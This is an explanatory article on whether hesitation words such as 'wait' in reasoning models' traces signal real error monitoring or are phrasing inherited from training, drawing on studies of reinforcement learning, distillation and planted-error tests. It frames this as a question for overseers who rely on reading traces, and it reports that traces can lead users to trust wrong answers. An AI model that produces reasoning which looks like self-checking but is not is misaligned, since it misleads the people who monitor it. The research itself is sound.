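# Telling real error monitoring apart from learned phrases of doubt in reasoning traces

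## What a hesitation word could mean

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers. Researchers call this working the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. On a hard problem it can run to several pages as the model tries an approach, drops it, checks a sum and starts again. Traces are full of hesitation markers, which are words or phrases such as "wait", "hmm" and "let me double-check" that signal doubt or a fresh check. A marker may appear because the model has registered a mistake, or because the model learned to write that way from training text in which people and programs often said "wait".

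The difference matters to people who oversee AI systems because they read traces, or have programs read them, to catch errors and misconduct. If a model writes "wait" whether or not anything is wrong, an overseer can mistake a style of writing for a working safety check.

### Training, and the "aha moment"

Developers train these models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. This produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, selected set of examples. When those examples are worked reasoning traces, the model learns their phrasing as well as their methods. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes text like the successful attempts more likely.

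The best-known account of reinforcement learning for reasoning is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January of that year. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with no fine-tuning on traces beforehand, and named the result R1-Zero. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. An attempt earned reward for a correct final answer and for putting the working inside the required tags. Nothing scored the working itself. The training method then compared each attempt's reward $r_i$ with those of its group:

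$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and we ignore the reward for format, each right attempt gets a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The score applies to the whole attempt, so training reinforces a "wait" that led the model to fix its answer as much as one that did nothing, as long as both appear in right attempts.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. An intermediate version, working on an equation with nested square roots, broke off and wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." Then it started the problem over. DeepSeek presented this as a model learning to rethink. The company also counted uses of ten "reflective" words picked by three experts, and found that they rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" was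 almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek's paper describes the aha moment as this sudden increase. In *Inherited, Not Invented* (October 2026), Kou, Hou and colleagues call such markers the most visible sign of reasoning in language models.

The original evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. The excerpt that DeepSeek printed shows no mistake before the outburst, though it omits some lines that may contain one, and the fresh start begins by squaring both sides, as the first attempt did. The spike may also partly reflect longer responses, which contain more of every common word. Responses became much longer at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled their maximum length.

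To train R1, the model it released for general use, DeepSeek had human annotators rewrite some of R1-Zero's traces in a conversational style and had a language model rewrite more in the same way. It then fine-tuned on the rewritten traces before further rounds of training. DeepSeek warns that R1's vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

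### What real monitoring requires

Error monitoring, in the sense that matters here, is a process in which a mistake changes the model's internal state and that change leads the model to re-examine or correct the step. Spelled out, it is a chain of five events:

1. An error occurs in the trace.
2. An internal signal registers it. The model's hidden states, the numbers it computes as it processes the text, differ from what they would have been after a correct step.
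3. A marker appears because of that signal.
4. The model re-examines the step.
5. The answer changes.

A reader of the trace can see every event except the internal signal, and each later event can happen without the one before it.

A model can compute 17 × 24 by adding 17 × 20 and 17 × 4. In one trace, it gets the second product wrong, writes 340 + 58 = 398, and continues, "Wait, let me check that." In another, it correctly writes 340 + 68 = 408 and continues with the same words. A reader can tell which check was needed by doing the arithmetic, but not from the "Wait", because it appears in both traces.

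The text after "Wait" does not settle the matter either. If the model that wrote 398 rechecks 17 × 4, gets 68, and corrects the total to 408, it has done nothing that a model that wrote "Wait" after every product wouldn't also do. The correction proves that the re-check worked, but not that anything had registered the error before the word appeared. Establishing that requires comparing many wrong steps with many right ones, or looking inside the model.

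Needless checks are easy to find in real traces. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a long study of R1's traces, includes one for a school problem that asks how many bolts of fibre a robe takes if it needs 2 bolts of blue and half that much white. R1 computes 2 + 1 = 3, then writes "Wait, let me make sure I'm not making a mistake here", re-checks, and gets 3 again. It then writes "hold on", looks for other readings of the question, and gets 3, as it does once more after an "Alternatively". The study calls this rumination and concludes that such constant re-examination "does not indicate faithful process monitoring" of the sort people do. The trace shows that R1 can produce hesitation words when it has made no error, though one trace can't show how R1 behaves when a step is wrong.

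### Report, prompt, habit

A hesitation marker can play three roles. It is a report if it carries information about an error, which in practice means it appears more often after wrong steps than after right ones. It is a prompt if writing it causes a re-check, whether or not there is an error. It is a habit if it does neither, so the trace would continue the same way without it. "Learned hesitation" is the broader term for markers that a model writes because they fit the style of its training text or because training rewarded them, whether or not anything is wrong. Such a marker can be a habit or a useful prompt.

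The prompt role is plainest when somebody other than the model supplies the word. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, let models answer a question once, then asked again with a line added that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, this raised accuracy by 8.41 percentage points in cases where the model had been uncertain. The added line can't have reported anything about the model's state, since the experimenters wrote it. (Part of the gain may come simply from having a second attempt.)

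A hesitation word can also play more than one role. Kou and colleagues planted arithmetic errors in half-finished solutions and had a version of OLMo-3, a model whose developers have released its training stages, continue from there. "Wait" followed 73.7% of the passages with an error and 25.4% of the matching passages without one, so it was a report of error, but an unreliable one. When "Wait" followed a correct passage, it may still have caused a re-check, in which case the word was a report on average but only a prompt in many individual cases.

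The absence of a hesitation word is also ambiguous. A model can write 398 on one line and continue with 408 on the next without comment. Kou and colleagues list this among the limits of their study, since word counts only measure how often a word appears, and a model can reflect without using it.

Researchers have devised several kinds of test, and none covers the whole chain.

| Test | What it examines |
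|---|---|
| Tracing where the words come from | No link directly; whether training text alone could account for the marker |
| Planting an error and watching the continuation | From error to marker |
| Measuring what spontaneous revisions achieve | From re-examination to a changed, and better, answer |
| Inserting or deleting the words | From marker to re-examination and answer |
| Testing whether a written check affects the answer | From re-examination to answer |
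| Reading hidden states | From error to internal signal |
| Altering hidden states | From internal signal to marker and correction |

### From counted phrases to claims of monitoring

In practice people often skip the chain and infer the inner state directly from the words. Some build this inference into software. *TrigReason* (2026) describes a system that pairs a small reasoning model with a large one and has to detect when the small one is in trouble. Its developers took 960 traces from two small models, had a larger model pick out the steps that seemed to hesitate or stall, extracted the frequent phrases, and pruned the list by hand. A simple pattern matcher then looks for those phrases, and a match counts as the small model entering "a state of semantic hesitation". This may be good engineering, since a useful trigger only has to correlate with trouble, but it is a weaker basis for saying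 what goes on inside the model.

The inference is more explicit in *Reflective Recovery* (September 2026), in which Chen, Pi and colleagues set out to teach models to recover from their own mistakes. They collected traces that had ended in a wrong answer, cut each one off partway (usually at the midpoint), and had the model continue from the cut five times. They then fine-tuned the model on the continuations that reached the right answer, leaving the failed first part out of the training signal. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on an equal number of ordinary successful traces. On the 2025 AIME, the smaller of their two models scored 30.0% before fine-tuning, 37.5% after training on the recovery data, and 34.7% after training on the ordinary data.

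Chen and colleagues then counted phrases to test whether the gain came from real resilience or from memorised templates. On the 2024 AIME, the two models wrote "let me verify" and "let me double-check" about equally often. The recovery model wrote "I was wrong" 88 times, against 60 for the comparison model, and "reconsider" 66 times, against 29. The researchers infer from these counts that the recovery model "can actively monitor its reasoning process and recover from errors".

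The counts aren't enough to support that conclusion. They are totals, and don't show how many errors each model made, whether an "I was wrong" followed an error, or whether a correction came after it. A model that made more mistakes, or wrote longer traces, could reach 88 without monitoring its errors any better.

The training method itself could also explain the rise in admissions of error. A continuation that begins inside a failed attempt and ends at the right answer will often contain such an admission, more often than a trace that went well from the start. A model fine-tuned on thousands of these continuations should write more admissions by imitation alone. Imitation would even explain the most suggestive detail, that admissions rose while routine checking phrases did not. Some of the failed traces may also have gone wrong only after the cut, in which case the beginning given to the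 model contained no error to recover from.

The method still improves accuracy, and better recovery from errors is a reasonable guess at why. One could test this by showing both models the same planted errors and matching correct steps, then measuring which model tells them apart better.

### The case against reading traces as thoughts

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people should stop looking for meaning that a human reader can use in reasoning or thinking traces, which they prefer to call by the neutral term "intermediate tokens". Their leading example is the aha moment. A person may say "aha" to mark a sudden change of inner state, but they argue that a language model has no such state, and that after it writes "aha", its next step of computation differs from the one before only in that the text is one token longer.

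This is a weaker argument against monitoring than it seems. The text so far does determine everything a model carries forward. But the computation that produced the "aha" took all the earlier text as input, including any mistakes, and a mistake could have changed that computation. The chain above requires only such a change, and we would have to look at hidden states to find out whether it happens.

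Their experimental evidence is stronger. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), from the same group at Arizona State University, trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a step-by-step trace of a standard search algorithm called A*, and the resulting path. Because A* has exact rules, a program can check every line of a model's trace, which nobody can do for pages of English. The models often gave correct paths after invalid traces. The researchers then paired each maze with the trace from a different maze. Models trained on these mismatched traces did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and better on unfamiliar types of maze. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy further without making the traces more valid.

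Kambhampati and colleagues report a similar result in question answering, where fine-tuning on incorrect traces that came with correct answers beat fine-tuning on correct traces. They also report a user study in which people were more likely to accept a wrong answer when they saw a trace beside it.

These results refute the argument that the words in a trace must carry their ordinary meaning because writing the trace improves the answer. They don't show that any particular word in a large model's trace is meaningless, because the maze traces are lists of grid cells and costs, with no "wait" and no doubt to express. Kambhampati and colleagues allow that traces may sometimes have a meaning people can read, but deny that they must, and put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to rely on that meaning for safety. Kou and colleagues' tests with planted errors partly meet that burden by showing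 that, in at least one model, whether "wait" appears depends in part on whether the previous step was wrong.

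## How models come to write "wait"

If "wait" is a learned habit, it should be possible to find out where models learned it. Kou and colleagues tried to do this by counting the word at successive points in training. They grouped 120 released or final models by training method and ran them on problems from MATH-500. Where developers had also released checkpoints (saved copies from earlier in training), they tested those too. They counted "wait" in every spelling, per 1,000 tokens of output, and treated it as near absent if a model wrote it less than once per 20,000 tokens (0.05 per 1,000).

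### Reinforcement learning seldom introduces the word

Kou and colleagues counted 18 runs of zero-RL, the kind of training used for R1-Zero, on base models that don't use "wait". Four of the runs were their own. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" stayed near absent in 17 of the 18 runs. This is evidence against the impression, left by DeepSeek's aha moment, that models discover the word while training for reward.

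One of these models, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, improved from 10.8% to 91.4% on MATH-500, partly because its base model does poorly with the prompt format. The trained model wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B, by distillation, which means training a model on text written by another, usually stronger, model, in this case R1. The distilled model writes "wait" 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens.

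The same thing happened with other base models. Developers had fine-tuned 14 models on reasoning traces, starting from bases that did not use "wait", and 13 of the fine-tuned models wrote it at least 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens. The exception, NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, opens sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) had already reported the contrast on the 2024 AIME, where "wait" and "maybe" were common in a distilled model's answers and almost absent from those of DAPO-32B, a zero-RL model. DAPO's developers had published a trace in which "wait a moment" seemed to emerge during training. Kou and colleagues regard that trace as an isolated case because DAPO writes "wait" less than once in 100,000 tokens.

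The figure of 17 out of 18 depends on which runs count. The researchers excluded released models that scored less than half of their published accuracy in the new evaluation, or that ran out of space on at least a fifth of their responses. They added this rule after seeing some poor scores, which is a reason for suspicion, but without the rule the figure is 22 out of 23.

The exception is General-Reasoner, a zero-RL model trained from the base version of Qwen3-4B. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. The trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly to open corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." Kou and colleagues suspect that the base model already had a latent tendency to write "wait", because Qwen3's developers describe a pretraining stage with extra reasoning and synthetic data, though it is unclear whether that stage included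 reasoning traces. But the base model can't be the whole explanation, because when the researchers ran their own reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B, the rate rose briefly to 0.08 per 1,000 tokens and ended at 0.03.

Training could in principle amplify "wait" even in a base model that writes it only once in 400,000 tokens. None of the 18 runs used a model larger than 32 billion parameters. R1-Zero is far larger, and the late spike in its use of "wait" may be a second exception.

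The zero-RL models may still check their work without writing "wait", but apparently they don't use other hesitation markers when they do. In three of the researchers' own runs, "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" did not replace "wait". Nearly every occurrence of a sentence opener on their list was "however".

### OLMo-3, stage by stage

OLMo-3 gives the clearest view of the word's arrival, because its developers released checkpoints from every stage.

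| Stage of OLMo-3 7B | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| After mid-training | 35.7% | 4.03 |
| Finished base model | 51.2% | 4.94 |
| After RL-Zero | 84.9% | 12.68 |

Mid-training is a shorter stage that follows pretraining and uses a more selective mix of text. OLMo-3's mix included reasoning traces, and the rate of "wait" rose about a hundredfold across this stage. The timing is consistent with the model imitating those traces, but much else in the training text changed too, so the rise can't be traced to particular documents. The low rate after pretraining is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that solves one problem in a thousand may write few worked solutions in which "wait" could appear.

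RL-Zero, the developers' name for their zero-RL run, then more than doubled the rate of "wait". The share of uses written as "Wait," with a capital and a comma, fell from 88.9% in the base model to 37.5% by the end. The average sentence beginning with the word shrank from 11.8 words to 6.1, and chains such as "Wait, wait" became almost twice as common. On one problem that both versions solve, in traces of broadly similar length, the base model writes "wait" 10 times and the final model 36 times. The base model writes "Wait, is that correct?", while the final model writes "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", which restates something that was already right.

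Reinforcement learning doesn't always raise the rate of "wait" in a model that already uses the word. Kou and colleagues ran their own version from the same OLMo-3 base for 400 steps, and the rate ended at 0.81 times its starting value, whereas the developers' run had reached 1.58 times by the same step. A variant with a penalty for drifting away from the base was inconclusive. In another branch of OLMo-3, the developers fine-tuned the model on reasoning traces before reinforcement learning, which then raised the rate only from 3.9 to 4.5.

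*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) reports a similar result for backtracking, which means abandoning a line of reasoning and returning to an earlier point. Reinforcement learning left the overall amount of backtracking about the same but reduced it on failed attempts, from 31.4 to 27.7 on the paper's measure. The paper concludes that training moved backtracking towards problems the model could solve. Part of the shift may occur because a better model solves harder problems, which take more backtracking. That would change the mix of successful attempts even if the model's habits stayed the same.

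### Planting the word and watching it disappear

The comparisons so far are observational, and the models differ in much more than whether their training text contained "wait". Kou and colleagues therefore took Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model that doesn't use the word, and fine-tuned it on 512 correct traces in which sentences opened with "Wait,". Then they applied the same reinforcement learning as in their other runs. They had predicted that this would make the model use the word more often.

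Fine-tuning on 512 traces was enough to bring the rate of "wait" to 7.52 per 1,000 tokens, well above R1-Distill's. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model never wrote "wait" in about 3.1 million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

Response length could explain why "wait" disappeared. The researchers had capped responses at 3,072 tokens, and 48.4% of the fine-tuned model's responses hit the cap. A response cut off before its answer earns no reward, so training favoured shorter responses, and the average length fell from 2,466 tokens to 767. "Wait" tends to prolong a response, so training might have removed it for that reason alone.

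Two further runs address this. In the first, the researchers fine-tuned on only 64 traces, so far fewer responses reached the cap (18.5%), and the word still almost disappeared. In the second, they used 512 traces again and raised the cap to 8,192 tokens. They had decided beforehand to conclude that training penalised the word itself if its rate in finished responses fell below a fifth of the starting rate. The rate fell from 7.45 per 1,000 tokens to less than 0.01, while accuracy rose from 43.9% to 68.2%.

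This is good evidence that length isn't the main cause, though it doesn't fully rule it out. In the second run, 23.3% of responses still hit the longer cap at the start. These unfinished responses may have affected training, and counting only finished responses afterwards doesn't remove that effect.

The researchers also tried opening sentences in the 512 traces with a neutral word, "Next," and reinforcement learning under the short cap kept 12% of the uses. Some of the loss of "wait" therefore looks like general pruning of sentence openers, though "wait" was pruned more heavily. A plausible reason for the loss is that the planted word served no purpose. The traces were short and already correct, and the researchers could replace the opener with "Next," or delete it and still have a usable trace. OLMo-3 learned "wait" as part of whole reasoning traces, where it may more often have led to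 a useful re-check.

### What an outcome reward strengthens

Kou and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning could spread a useful "wait" without tying it to errors. Because the reward scores the whole attempt, a "wait" that tends to precede a useful re-check is reinforced wherever it occurs in successful attempts, even after correct steps. Training then strengthens the link from "wait" to the re-check but does not directly strengthen the link from an error to "wait".

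A small example shows how this works. Suppose each problem has one risky step, which the model gets wrong 20% of the time. The model has no sense of its own mistakes and writes "wait" at random in half of its attempts. Whenever it does, it re-checks the step, which repairs half of the errors and does no harm otherwise. In 100 attempts, we would expect:

| | With "wait" | Without "wait" |
|---|---|---|
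| Step was right | 40 attempts, 40 succeed | 40 attempts, 40 succeed |
| Step was wrong | 10 attempts, 5 succeed | 10 attempts, 0 succeed |

Attempts with "wait" succeed 90% of the time and attempts without it 80%. The overall average is 85%, so attempts with "wait" get a positive score on average and attempts without it a negative one, and training makes the word more frequent. All 45 successful attempts that contain "wait" get the same credit, although 40 of them had no error to repair. A model like this one would end up writing "wait" everywhere, and its accuracy would improve.

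The top row of the table also shows a gap in the argument. After a right step, the model succeeds whether or not it writes "wait", so over many attempts training favours neither choice. Writing "wait" improves the chance of success only after a wrong step. If the model's hidden states already distinguish wrong steps from right ones, even roughly, the same shared reward can teach it to hesitate mainly after wrong ones. Training leads to indiscriminate hesitation only to the extent that the model can't tell the two situations apart, or that what it learns in one carries over to the other.

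Chance can also contribute, since a useless word may happen to appear in the successful attempts within any small group. Kou and colleagues compare this to B. F. Skinner's "superstitious" pigeons, which repeated whatever they had been doing when food arrived. If this were the cause, larger groups of attempts should produce fewer useless habits. Kou and colleagues planned experiments to test this but did not run them.

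Before their main experiments, the researchers predicted that "wait" would become less connected to errors during OLMo-3's RL-Zero run, appearing more often after correct steps and separating them from wrong ones no better than before. The word did appear more often after correct steps, but in tests with planted errors it separated wrong steps from right ones better at the end of training than at the start.

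The experiment with the planted word also counts against a simple version of the argument, in which a word is reinforced just because it appears in successful attempts. At the start of reinforcement learning, about two in five attempts succeeded and "wait" was common in finished responses, so the word must have been rewarded often, yet it disappeared. Training favors a word only if attempts with it do better than attempts without it.

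### What students copy from their teachers

Distillation passes on the word "wait" much more reliably than reinforcement learning creates it, but it does not necessarily pass on the checking. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) damaged a teacher model's traces in different ways to study what a student model learns from them. The teacher was QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, and the student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which almost never used reasoning keywords such as "wait" or "alternatively" before training. Each version of the training set had about 4,600 traces, and the scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

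| What the student trained on | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 56.7% |
| Intact, correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| Traces with 70% of digits randomised | 62.0% |
| Traces with all reasoning keywords removed | 63.0% |
| Traces with all steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Traces with 67% of steps deleted | 53.5% |

The small differences here are not reliable. For instance, removing 20% of the keywords did more damage than removing 50%. The larger difference is that changing what the steps contain eliminated about a third to a half of the student's gain, while breaking up their order eliminated all of it.

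The word and the benefit come apart in both directions. A student whose training traces had lost their keywords kept most of the improvement, perhaps because the traces still showed re-checking even without the usual announcement. The student that trained on traces with two-thirds of the steps missing used 45 times as many keywords as before and scored lower than it had with no training at all. (Its training traces were also much shorter, which may account for some of the drop.)

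After training on shuffled text, the student began over 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". No reasoning step comes before the first word of a response, so an opening "wait" can't indicate an error in the model's own work. The student learned this hesitation from text in which the experimenters had separated such words from whatever originally preceded them.

Students can lose the habit by imitation as well. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained a model to predict the products of chemical reactions. They started from the released version of Qwen3-8B, which already reasons at length, and fine-tuned it on 40,000 traces from a stronger model, Kimi K3. They counted phrases such as "wait", "let me reconsider" and "alternatively":

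| Source of the traces | Phrases per 1,000 tokens | Traces with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 11.9 | 100% |
| Kimi K3's training traces | 0.23 | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning | 0.27 | 12.6% |

Accuracy rose from 1.2% to 31.0% during the same fine-tuning. Two later rounds of training on the student's own outputs brought it to 42.8% and barely changed the student's style. The researchers had shown Kimi K3 the correct product and asked for a concise account under fixed headings. That probably explains why its traces contain so little doubt, since it had little to search for and little room to change course.

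They then tried to bring back the reconsidering. An instruction to consider alternatives raised the phrases about 2.4-fold, to 0.66 per 1,000 tokens, but did not measurably change accuracy. When they told the student that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, the phrases became 8 to 18 times as common as in an ordinary response. Depending on the stage of training, the student abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. Asking the question again from scratch corrected about 17%. In these tests, the phrases followed the request to reconsider and had little to do with whether the answer was wrong.

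Aneesh and colleagues suggest that the student never learned when and how to revise, because its training traces rarely showed revision, though they say their results don't establish this. Their count is also crude, since the list of phrases includes "instead" and "rather than", which often have nothing to do with doubt. Nobody has checked the list against human judgements.

Students also copy length. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, the model trained on worked demonstrations wrote longer traces than its base (8,361 tokens on average against 7,148) but backtracked less. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) concludes that distilled students reproduce a teacher's verbosity without the policy behind it.

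*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) proposes a way to trace such inheritance sentence by sentence. It takes a sentence from the distilled model and compares the probabilities that the teacher and the student before distillation assign to it. If the teacher's is much higher, the sentence counts as the teacher's. The method could sort individual uses of "wait" by origin, but it wouldn't show whether an error came just before them.

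### An inherited word can still report errors

Models mostly copy "wait", but the word may still be a sign of an error, just as children learn "oops" from adults and still say it mainly when they have dropped something.

Imitation could even teach a model to monitor itself. When "wait" follows errors more often than sound steps in the training traces, a model will predict "wait" more accurately if its hidden states represent those errors, so ordinary next-token training pushes it to connect the two. This only works if the connection exists in the text. Li and colleagues' shuffled traces had lost much of it, and Kimi K3's chemistry traces contained few examples to learn from.

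OLMo-3 fits this account. Its base model, trained on reasoning traces but not yet with reinforcement learning, already wrote "wait" more often after planted errors than after correct steps.

A "wait" that arose from reward alone would be no more trustworthy. A reward that favours re-checking could produce an opening like General-Reasoner's "Wait, there's a discrepancy here" even after a correct step, though the phrase reads like a report of something the model has found.

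## Planting an error and watching for a reaction

Researchers can test whether a model writes "wait" in response to errors by planting one, a method called error injection. They take a correct partial solution, make a copy with one wrong step, and have the model continue from both.

In the earlier example of 17 × 24, the clean copy would end with 408 and the copy with the planted error with 398. The model continues each copy as the start of its own trace. The copies differ only in the mistake and its consequences, so a consistent difference between the continuations over many problems must come from the mistake.

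The clean copy is essential because it shows how often the model writes "wait" when no error has been planted. If a model writes "wait" after 95% of planted errors and 95% of correct steps, the word is no evidence of an error. A model that writes it after 20% of errors and 2% of correct steps reacts to fewer errors, but its "wait" is far better evidence that something is wrong, since it is ten times as likely after an error as after a correct step.

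In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues planted mistakes in models' reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) describes their "adding mistakes" test as inserting one mistaken step into a chain. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, points out that they were measuring whether conclusions stay consistent with the steps, not whether models correct themselves. If the final answer stays the same despite the mistake, a researcher studying faithfulness may conclude that the written steps had little influence on it, while a researcher studying self-correction may count the same result as a success. It therefore helps to look at what the model writes just after the mistake as well as at the answer.

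The model should also get no hint that anything is wrong, since the chemistry model in the previous section filled its answers with phrases of doubt when merely asked to reconsider. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes "mid-generation self-correction", in which a model fixes a planted error as it continues, from the older practice of asking it to review finished work.

### Sensitivity and criterion

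Kou and colleagues ran the paired test on OLMo-3. They planted one arithmetic error per problem and recorded whether a hesitation marker appeared within the next two sentences. The hit rate is how often a marker follows an error, and the false-alarm rate is how often it follows a correct passage. From these they calculated two standard measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people pick out a faint signal from noise:

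$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})\,]$$

The function $z$ turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so $z(50\%)$ is 0, $z(84\%)$ is about 1 and $z(16\%)$ is about −1. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the marker separates errors from correct steps, and is 0 if the marker follows both equally often. The criterion, $c$, is lower the more readily the marker appears overall. The model that writes "wait" 95% of the time, whether or not the step is correct, has a $d'$ of 0 and a $c$ of −1.64. The model that reacts to 20% of errors and 2% of correct steps has a $d'$ of about 1.2 and a $c$ of about 1.4.

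In the OLMo-3 base model, "wait" followed 47.1% of the passages with an error and 19.9% of the clean ones. Since $z(47.1\%)$ is −0.073 and $z(19.9\%)$ is −0.845, $d'$ is −0.073 + 0.845 = 0.77, and $c$ is half of 0.073 + 0.845, or 0.46. The same calculation for the model after RL-Zero gives the second row:

| OLMo-3 7B | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after a correct passage | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
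| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| After RL-Zero | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

Training made the model write "wait" more readily and also made the word a better detector of planted errors. The 95% confidence interval for the final $d'$ runs from 1.16 to 1.44, well above the base model's value. Counting the word alone would have given a different impression, because its overall rate rose about two and a half times during training, while the false-alarm rate rose by only about a quarter.

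These formulas are easiest to understand by imagining a hidden quantity that tends to be higher after errors and produces "wait" whenever it crosses a threshold. Under this assumption, $d'$ can be converted to AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random error above a random correct step, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC would be about 0.71 for the base model's "wait" and about 0.82 for the trained model's. The formulas only summarise behaviour, so they don't show that the model contains such a quantity.

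Kou and colleagues had chosen in advance to count any marker, including "hmm", "actually" and "but". On that count, sensitivity is lower but follows the same course, from 0.57 to 1.09. Presumably the wider list catches more words that have nothing to do with errors. It is also the count they report for the other branch of OLMo-3, where reinforcement learning came after fine-tuning on reasoning traces:

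| Any marker | $d'$ before RL | $d'$ after RL | $c$ before RL | $c$ after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, RL-Zero from the base | 0.57 | 1.09 | 0.11 | −0.24 |
| 7B, RL after fine-tuning | 0.82 | 1.02 | −0.14 | −0.19 |
| 32B, RL after fine-tuning | 0.97 | 0.86 | −0.20 | −0.05 |

Kou and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning after fine-tuning left the alarm "almost unchanged". That describes the 32B model well and the 7B model a little less well, since the 7B model's sensitivity rose by 0.20. The two 7B models still end up close together. Perhaps the worked traces had already taught the fine-tuned model most of the connection between errors and markers that the other model learned from reward. That would fit the idea that imitation can teach monitoring, but each row comes from a single training run, and the two branches used different prompts and sampling settings.

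### When most steps are right

Half the passages in the paired test contain an error. With that mix, a "wait" from the trained model would follow an error 74% of the time. In ordinary traces most steps are presumably correct, so false alarms have many more chances to occur. If a fraction $p$ of steps are wrong, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{wait}) = \frac{p \times \text{hit rate}}{p \times \text{hit rate} + (1-p) \times \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

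Suppose that 5% of steps are wrong. This figure is an assumption, since Kou and colleagues did not measure how often OLMo-3 goes wrong. In 1,000 steps, 50 would be wrong and 950 right:

| | Base model | After RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps followed by "wait" | 24 | 37 |
| Right steps followed by "wait" | 189 | 241 |
| Share of "waits" that follow an error | 11% | 13% |

Sensitivity rose by two-thirds, yet a single "wait" tells a reader hardly more than before. At this error rate, its value as evidence depends on the ratio of the hit rate to the false-alarm rate, which rose only from 2.4 to 2.9. The absence of a "wait" became more informative, lowering the chance of an error from the assumed 5% to 1.8% in the trained model, compared with 3.4% in the base model. On harder problems, where perhaps 20% of steps are wrong, a "wait" from the trained model would mean an error 42% of the time.

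An alarm that is wrong seven times out of eight can still be worth acting on, depending on what the re-check does. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, works this out for a system that retries an answer whenever a detector flags it. Let $R$ be the rate at which a retry repairs a wrong answer and $D$ the rate at which it spoils a right one. If a share $q$ of the flagged answers are wrong, retrying helps on average when $qR$ is greater than $(1-q)D$, which means

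$$q > \frac{D}{R+D}$$

The same reasoning applies to a re-check within a trace. If re-checks never do harm, $D$ is 0 and any alarm is worth acting on, ignoring the extra text. The chemistry model, by contrast, spoiled right answers much more readily than it repaired wrong ones when told that its answer was wrong, so the alarm would have had to be right about 79–84% of the time for the model to gain from it. The repair rate in Hegde was so low that, with the same number of retries, even a perfect detector would have recovered only an estimated 66 of 1,319 questions.

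### Noticing, locating, repairing, recovering

A model can respond to a planted error in several ways, and experiments often measure only one of them:

- **Noticing**: the model continues differently than it would have from the clean copy, for instance by writing "wait".
- **Locating**: it identifies the wrong step, which in the example is 17 × 4 = 58 and not the addition after it.
- **Repairing**: it replaces 58 with 68.
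- **Recovering the answer**: it ends with 408.

A model can express doubt or correct the answer without finding the planted error. Suppose the trace computes 17 × 24 as 340 + 58, when the second term should be 68. The model can write "wait", suspect the addition, add 340 and 58 again, and confirm 398. Or it can multiply 17 × 24 by another method and get 408 without ever noticing that 58 was wrong.

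The usual way to measure locating is to ask. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, gave several models BIG-Bench Mistake, a benchmark in which the task is to find the first wrong step in a written solution. These are some of the scores:

| | Arithmetic | Tracking swapped objects | Closing brackets | Logical deduction | Sorting words |
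|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (not a reasoning model) | 44.0% | 62.3% | 17.1% | 40.7% | 35.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 89.4% | 86.3% | 42.4% | 31.4% | 30.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 90.7% | 92.0% | 73.5% | 78.3% | 50.7% |
| o3 | 91.0% | 92.0% | 88.7% | 82.7% | 64.3% |

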